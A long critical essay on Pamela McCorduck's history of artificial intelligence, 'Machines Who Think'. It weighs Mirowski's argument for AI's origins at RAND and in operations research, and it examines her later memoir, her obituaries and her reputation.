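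He also thinks Newell and Simon kept their goals vague on purpose. Sometimes they said they were simulating human thought closely enough for a machine to replace a person. At other times they offered clients programs that would help people do their jobs, whether or not the programs worked like the mind. According to Mirowski, McCorduck kept the first aim and "banished" the second, although the second had taken up most of the programming work and done more to keep clients' support. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran computing research at the Pentagon in the 1960s, had argued for helping people in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Mirowski says von Neumann also had this aim in the last decade of his life.

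In the early 1950s RAND had the largest concentration of programmers in the world and was the main American center for operations research. The Logic Theorist came out of RAND, where, Mirowski says, people expected anyone with an idea about intelligence to put it into code. That helps explain why only Newell and Simon had a working program to bring to Dartmouth. Mirowski proposes a different founding event for AI, the gathering of a RAND team in 1950 to study what it called "applied robotology". As Merrill Flood described the idea in 1951, scientists from different fields would work on a problem such as learning and have to express their ideas as the design of an object, which would avoid "just plain hot air".

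Early AI researchers also depended overwhelmingly on military money, especially from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, between 1962 and 1975. Mirowski says Licklider at DARPA and Marvin Denicoff at the Office of Naval Research justified AI as a contribution to command, communications and logistics. Universities at first housed AI where operations research already existed, such as in business schools, and some electrical engineers and computer scientists were hostile to it.

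Mirowski uses the same idea to explain why Britain, which had Turing and an early lead in cybernetics, fell at least a decade behind in AI. British operations researchers kept to rough methods and hand-collected data, he says, while the Americans took up the computer. He also finds similar mathematics in AI and operations research. For example, a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad uses ideas from game theory, which operations researchers also used.

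### Where his account is open to doubt

Mirowski explains Newell, Simon and RAND much better than McCorduck did. He has less to say about McCarthy and Minsky. Nilsson reports that McCarthy traced his interest to a 1948 symposium on the brain and behavior, and that Minsky wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks. McCarthy said he chose the name "artificial intelligence" to distinguish the subject from automata theory, a narrow branch of mathematics, and to avoid cybernetics and arguments with Norbert Wiener, its leading figure. Neither reason involves operations research, though Mirowski may still be right that that field's troubles made the name attractive to others.

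Newell's route into AI fits both accounts. At a RAND seminar in September 1954, he heard Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory describe a program that learned to recognize letters. Nilsson quotes Simon as saying that Newell always called this his "conversion experience". The seminar took place at RAND, as Mirowski would expect, but the program came from work on pattern recognition.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, tabulated the disputes that had shaped the field. His table shows AI splitting from cybernetics and from pattern recognition after 1955, and it does not mention operations research by name. McCorduck was evidently not alone in leaving operations research out, but Newell warned readers that he was a partisan, so his table cannot settle the matter. In one entry that fits Mirowski's argument, Newell wrote that from 1960 a dispute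 over whether to replace humans or help them isolated AI.

It is also hard to tell whether Newell and Simon were vague for tactical reasons. McCorduck reports in *Allen Newell*, a chapter of her memoir, that Newell said at the end of his life that he had devoted his career to understanding the human mind. Minsky joked to her in 1974 that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to care how humans work, while his own group pretended not to. Newell and Simon may simply have wanted both to understand people and to build something useful.

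Some of Mirowski's other links are weakly supported. Researchers can take military money for reasons different from the sponsor's. Similar mathematics does not prove that one field came from the other, since both could have borrowed from game theory. He also doesn't rule out simpler explanations for the British delay, such as less money and fewer computers.

Mirowski had a stake in the argument too. In 2002 he had published *Machine Dreams*, a history of how computers and military research changed economics, and his notes refer readers to it twice. If AI had the same origins, his thesis would extend to another field. That is a good reason to check his evidence, which other historians can do because McCorduck gave her transcripts to an archive.

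The two accounts are also easier to combine than Mirowski suggests. A later history, *Building the Second Mind* (2022), begins by calling AI "a universal of human thought, developed over centuries", then gives Newell, Shaw and Simon's time at RAND a chapter before Dartmouth. People could have known the old stories about thinking machines and still needed RAND's computers and military money to build one.

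### The defense and the 2004 edition

McCorduck did not present *Machines Who Think* as academic history, and Newell wrote in 1983 that it had no "deliberate historiographic pretensions". He expected real histories of AI to come later, as objective as historians of science could make them. Although he describes himself as an insider, Nilsson quotes this prediction at the end of his preface and adds, "Perhaps it is now".

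Mirowski accepted that McCorduck had called her book personal, but objected that she had not revealed how far her ties to Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists had colored it. Calling the book personal is a fair answer to complaints that it is selective or admiring, but does not excuse a factual claim about AI's origins that one of her own interviews contradicted.

Simon called the book "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades". The publisher's page for McCorduck's 2004 edition dates this endorsement to March 2004, but Simon died in February 2001. The endorsement may come from around the time of an email McCorduck quotes, in which he urged her, a few months before his death, to bring the book back into print. He was praising the 1979 text and cannot have read the finished afterword. Simon knew the early years as well as anyone, but he was also one of the book's heroes. Mirowski's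 complaint was that McCorduck had adopted Simon's view of the field, so Simon would probably have found the book reliable whether or not Mirowski was right.

On her web page for the new edition, McCorduck quoted the opening of Mirowski's review as praise, ending the extract one sentence before the phrase "bemused condescension". Authors often trim reviews like this, but readers of the page would not learn that he thought she had left out much of AI's origins. She also kept the frame story, writing that a small group of farsighted scientists had understood that the computer would let them realize "this longstanding dream".

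Mirowski describes McCorduck's timeline as trending upward, which implies that she played down AI's failures. Her chapter summaries from 1979 give this a little support. They do not mention the Lighthill report of 1973, in which the mathematician James Lighthill criticized British AI research, or the loss of American funding that Sue Curry Jansen, in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, treats as the first AI winter. But the summaries are only a few sentences long, so they leave out a great deal.

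McCorduck begins the 2004 afterword with the boom of the early 1980s, when AI became "a celebrity science" amid a "notorious publicity and commercial frenzy". This was a frank description from a co-author of *The Fifth Generation*. She was more defensive when she presented the edition online, where she denied that AI was "the failure" its critics loved to claim and said that it was thriving. She explained that researchers had often dropped good ideas because the technology of the time was inadequate, and that a later generation had rediscovered them once the technology caught up.

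This explanation works very well for neural networks, which looked like a dead end in her 1979 history and now underlie the leading AI systems. It works less well for the expert systems of the 1980s. Nilsson repeats a story that McCarthy entered a male patient into MYCIN, a medical expert system, and reported that the patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. MYCIN accepted this because it had no rule that men do not get pregnant. A faster computer running the same rules would have made the same mistake.

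Nilsson put some of the blame for the AI winter on researchers who had a motive to exaggerate. He reported that DARPA's budget for basic AI and a related military computing program fell from $47 million to $31 million between 1987 and 1989. But he too moved on quickly, writing that the winter "endured only for a season". Jansen says it lasted through the 2008 financial crisis, which would put McCorduck's new edition in the middle of it. McCorduck could still have been right that AI "already permeates everyday life". Credit card companies were using it to spot unusual transactions, and many researchers avoided the name AI, calling their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

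The charge that she minimized AI's failures is therefore partly fair, because she reported them but tended to treat them as delays. She mentioned online that some people had found her too negative about robots she saw at a meeting in 2003. However, probably by mistake, she gave the length of the driverless-car race that had delighted Dreyfus as 30 miles instead of 142, which made the dismal result look better than it was.

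## Her memoir, the obituaries and her standing since, 2019–2026

McCorduck was nearly eighty when *This Could Be Important* came out in 2019. The title repeats what she had been telling other intellectuals about AI for decades, mostly without success. Early in the book, she writes that she has reached "a place of relatively serene and optimistic understanding, along with some grave misgivings". Most of the misgivings were new, as were some of her disclosures about her own stake in the subject, but her basic account of AI had changed much less.

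### How she judged her first history

On the day the first bound copy of *Machines Who Think* arrived, McCorduck wrote in her journal that it was "a superb book, that's all", and she did not revise that judgment in her memoir forty years later. But the memoir also includes two less flattering judgments. Newell sent her three pages of mostly praise but added that she should not have ignored linguistics and psychology, because leaving them out "distorts things improperly". She also feared that she had "fallen between two chairs", since she had written neither a sweeping scholarly history nor the popular book that would make her name.

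Newell and later Mirowski, who was writing about operations research, both thought McCorduck had separated AI from neighboring fields. Newell's complaint is also some evidence that the founders did not simply get the book they wanted.

The physicist Philip Morrison delighted McCorduck by calling *Machines Who Think* "splendid" and "judicious" in the March 1980 issue of Scientific American. Her editor told her that Morrison usually avoided books from her publisher, W. H. Freeman, because it was the magazine's book-publishing arm. She was less pleased with the final chapter. In 2019 she told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "very wishy washy" because she had not known whether the field would succeed, though its caution has held up better than the confidence of *The Fifth Generation*.

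The memoir also helps to explain why McCorduck was so quick to defend AI researchers. More than thirty publishers had rejected her history, *Machines Who Think*. In 1978 her department at the University of Pittsburgh supported her for tenure by only two to one, and the university put off a decision until it could see how the book did. Some colleagues complained that she had "sold out to the machines". The memoir's publisher describes this as a tenure fight over the book, but she gives other causes too, including an essay in which she had called the humanities demoralized and, according to one colleague, prejudice against a "threatening" woman.

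She saw the researchers as outsiders like herself. In the mid-1970s, she writes, a committee of computer scientists planned to leave AI out of a progress report on their field, and relented only when Donald Knuth, one of its most distinguished members, objected. The researchers were, as she put it, "attacked and derided", but they also lived largely on Pentagon money, which she felt less strongly.

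She had another reason for wanting them to succeed. In *The Male Gaze* she recalls once blurting out to Harold Cohen, the painter whose picture-making program was the subject of *Aaron's Code*, that if intelligence could exist outside "the male human cranium", then everything she had heard about women's minds was stupidity. She told Fridman that she had not known this about herself until she said it. The motive is sympathetic, but it means Weizenbaum was more right about her partisanship in 1979 than either of them could have known.

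### Regrets and worries

McCorduck's regret in that chapter is about her old expectation that AI would be free of bigotry, "a subconscious hope for AI I kept even from myself". She now blamed both the past decisions that programs learn from and the programmers, most of them white or Asian men, who choose the first labels and decide how much weight to give each fact.

She also called her old belief that more intelligence was like more virtue "unexamined", but told Fridman, "In a way, I still believe that." She added that there were many kinds of intelligence and that machines would need them. According to the publisher's harsher description of her memoir, "she should always have known", as a student of the humanities, that any human endeavor carries a risk of great evil. Weizenbaum had published a book about that risk in 1976.

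In 2019 McCorduck wrote about her worries over bots that interfered in elections, companies that sold their users' data, and the Chinese government's use of face recognition and citizen scores. When she had an illness that her doctors could diagnose but not cure, she considered giving her medical records to a firm that claimed to search millions of scientific papers for remedies. She decided against it because, she wrote, "Silicon Valley had already lost my trust".

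McCorduck was torn about military work. She shared the revulsion of the Google employees who had protested against Pentagon contracts, but she had been born in Liverpool during the Blitz and wrote, "I cannot be a pacifist". She wanted the United States to have the best possible defenses. Her 2019 comments can be read as an answer to Weizenbaum's objection about weapons, which she and Feigenbaum had left unanswered in 1983.

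She wrote in the last chapter that her greatest worry about AI was "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine". This fits her view that people would get the first rules for AI wrong and have to revise them by trial and error. She thought it possible but unlikely that machines would subjugate or destroy humanity.

She was less patient with Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others who had warned in the mid-2010s that AI might end the human race. "These guys have always been the smartest one on the block," she told friends, and now something smarter was threatening them. She borrowed the phrase "male gaze" from the film critic Laura Mulvey, who had argued in 1975 that films treat women as objects for male viewers. McCorduck found that she could replace women with AI in many of Mulvey's sentences.

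She had treated Dreyfus and Weizenbaum the same way. Some of the men may well have been vain, but that has no bearing on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. She did better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* she called "a crackling study". She agreed with him that a profound challenge was coming but disagreed about control, which she thought could never be complete.

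She also trusted senior people in the field more than alarmed outsiders. In 2014 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife endowed AI100, a hundred-year study at Stanford of AI's effects on society. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a meeting in Puerto Rico, and Musk gave $10 million for research. McCorduck described AI100 as measured and rational and the institute's effort as a flash of "male-gaze egos".

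AI100's first report, in 2016, found no imminent threat to humankind. Its panelists were eminent researchers, and McCorduck argued that they deserved attention because of their record. She was right, but they were also assessing their own field. Horvitz did not see the two efforts as rivals, and he had helped to organize the Puerto Rico meeting.

### What she kept of the old story

In a chapter on China, McCorduck comes surprisingly close to Mirowski. She scolds Silicon Valley libertarians for forgetting that without long, steady public investment in the Internet and AI "there would be no Silicon Valley". The Defense Department, she writes, kept paying for longer than any private investor would have. Her first history had played down this kind of cause, but here she uses it to argue about what governments should do now. When she returns to origins in the last chapter, she writes that "some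 mysterious but profound yearning" had led people to AI from the beginning.

Her conversation with Fridman shows the same difficulty with funding. She called the idea of an AI winter "a crock", because important basic research had continued through the 1980s and only the commercial side had suffered. A few minutes later she said that a lack of funding could kill science and gave Britain after the Lighthill report as the perfect example, which implies that Britain, at least, did have an AI winter.

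The frame story seems to have been McCorduck's own. Feigenbaum, one of her closest friends in the field, told her that when *Machines Who Think* came out he had considered the opening material on myths and early inventors "kind of baloney", and that it took him ten years to see her point. His initial disbelief in her main explanation of the field counts against the simplest version of the charge that she wrote down what the founders told her.

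McCorduck kept her faith in symbol processing. In her memoir she arranges intelligence along a line, with machine learning near the end that people share with bacteria and cheetahs, and symbolic reasoning at the human end. More than one researcher had told her that machine learning had "pretty much run its course in terms of research". She thought a revival of symbolic methods might come next, but allowed that it might be something different. Since then, however, machine learning has produced systems that can each hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

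McCorduck knew how much she owed to Simon. In 1983 Columbia gave him an honorary degree when it dedicated its new computer science building, and the two sat together while the provost gave a speech that she had largely written. By her account, Simon leaned over and asked whether she knew whose ideas those were. She laughed and thought they were Simon's, recycled by her, but he said they were Alan Perlis's, Allen Newell's and his own.

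### The memoir's first readers

Early readers of the memoir received it warmly. Jim Rutt, who interviewed her for Episode 20 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, told his listeners to buy it, which he said he did not normally do. He praised the writing most of all. They already knew each other, but he also gave an independent example of her books' influence. In the mid-1980s *The Fifth Generation*, her book with Feigenbaum, had persuaded him that the subject mattered and led him to learn Prolog, a logic-based programming language central to the Japanese project. He found that the number of ways to work through a problem grew too quickly, and he came to disagree with McCorduck and Feigenbaum, concluding that the Japanese would probably fail.

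The Computer History Museum in California published four excerpts from McCorduck's memoir in the spring of 2020. The museum's editors adopted her diagnosis of AI's critics in their introduction to one excerpt, *Panic and Privilege* (2020), where they wrote of a "dystopian world decried by threatened white males". They introduced another, *The Future*, by praising her "principled refusal" to side with either salvation or destruction. She was not quite that neutral, since she wrote near the end of the book that she was "still an optimist".

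The podcast Artificial Intelligence and You called her the field's "scribe" and compared her to James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's friend and biographer. The comparison is good, partly because Boswell was also devoted to his subject. But people introducing a guest or an excerpt seldom criticize the author, so none of this praise is strong evidence that her history was accurate.

### The obituaries

McCorduck died on October 18, 2021, at her home in Walnut Creek, California. Carnegie Mellon's obituary, by Aupperlee, appeared on October 27 and quoted her brother-in-law, Lee Marona, and two friends from the 1960s, Feigenbaum and Reddy. Feigenbaum said he had kept three deep friendships from those days, adding, "Now I have only two." Reddy made the largest claim for her influence, saying that many people had first encountered AI in her books and that she had affected what they thought of it while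 the field was still developing.

The other two people quoted were officials of the university. Martial Hebert, dean of the School of Computer Science, called her a "hugely influential chronicler". Keith Webster, dean of libraries, said that *The Fifth Generation* had influenced his career after a professor handed it to him in 1984. Webster's remark is the more useful of the two because it describes the book's effect on him.

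Carnegie Mellon had good reason to be grateful to her. It held her interviews, and its ETC Press had published her memoir. In 2018 she had given it rare books by Babbage and more than fifty calculators, early computers and cipher machines, including two Enigma machines that the German military used in the Second World War. At a celebration there that April, she heard that *Machines Who Think* had inspired a generation of leaders in the field. She repeated this in her memoir, and the press used a version of it in the book's description. The claim may well be true, but all three versions rest on praise given at an event in her honor, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

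Richard Sandomir's obituary in The New York Times, *Pamela McCorduck, Historian of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 80*, appeared on November 4. Sandomir calls her history "groundbreaking" in the opening, which Slashdot reposted under the same headline. McCorduck had called herself a "gofer" on *Computers and Thought*, but Feigenbaum, again a source, said that she had been essential to it.

Sandomir also quoted Mirowski's praise of her "powers of observation" and "conversational style", which would lead readers who knew nothing else about Mirowski to take him for an admirer. He described Mirowski's essay as a review of the 25th-anniversary edition, but it was about the 1979 book and appeared in 2003, the year before that edition. McCorduck's web page for the new edition had quoted the essay as praise, which may explain the mistake.

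The computer scientist Richard Lipton knew McCorduck through her husband and had taken a class from Newell as a graduate student. His post of November 8, *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021), is a friendly notice that soon turns to why AI has been more successful than his own field, the theory of computing. He credits her with helping to "make AI real" by writing its history. He also attributes to Simon the remark that she "was interacting with all the movers and shakers of AI" and was "an eyewitness to history".

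Simon is an unlikely source for this remark. He had been dead for twenty years, Lipton doesn't say when or where he made it, and it sounds like someone looking back on her life after her death. Lipton had just quoted Feigenbaum's comments from the Times, so he may have taken this one from the same obituary and misattributed it.

Other small errors spread in the same weeks. Sandomir and Lipton both wrote that she had taught at Carnegie Mellon. Aupperlee avoided that mistake but called *Machines Who Think* a novel. *Pamela McCorDuck Dies* (2021), a summary of the Times obituary reposted on a blog, called her a co-editor of *Computers and Thought*, though she had been a gofer on the book. The blogger added that he and his colleagues had used some of her books in training exercises in the early days of AI. That is modest evidence of influence, but it comes from outside her circle of friends.

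### Historians of power and the story of one quest

Researchers who approach AI through power and institutions still use McCorduck's first book. *Works Cited*, the bibliography of a University of Cambridge project on histories of AI, includes the 1979 edition. Nearby entries cover consumer surveillance, the automated policing of truck drivers, race and computation, and women in British and American computing. The listing doesn't show what the Cambridge researchers think of her. They could be using her for the interviews, as Mirowski did, or as an example of the kind of history they want to replace.

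The linguist Emily Bender has a more basic objection to any single story of AI. Bender (2026) argues that the term is hard to define because people keep taking it over to mean different things. Programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate and produce plausible text are separate systems, she writes, and grouping them under one name is part of a marketing pitch. If she is right, a history that runs from Hephaestus's attendants to modern software may trace a shared label more than a single subject.

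McCorduck could have replied that her subject was the wish, and that people with the same wish can build very different machines. The boundaries between the systems have also weakened, since one language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions. But Bender's point about the name applies to the 1950s. McCorduck recorded well the choices and bargains that made the work of Newell, Simon and McCarthy part of one field called AI, and an ancient wish does little to explain those choices and bargains.
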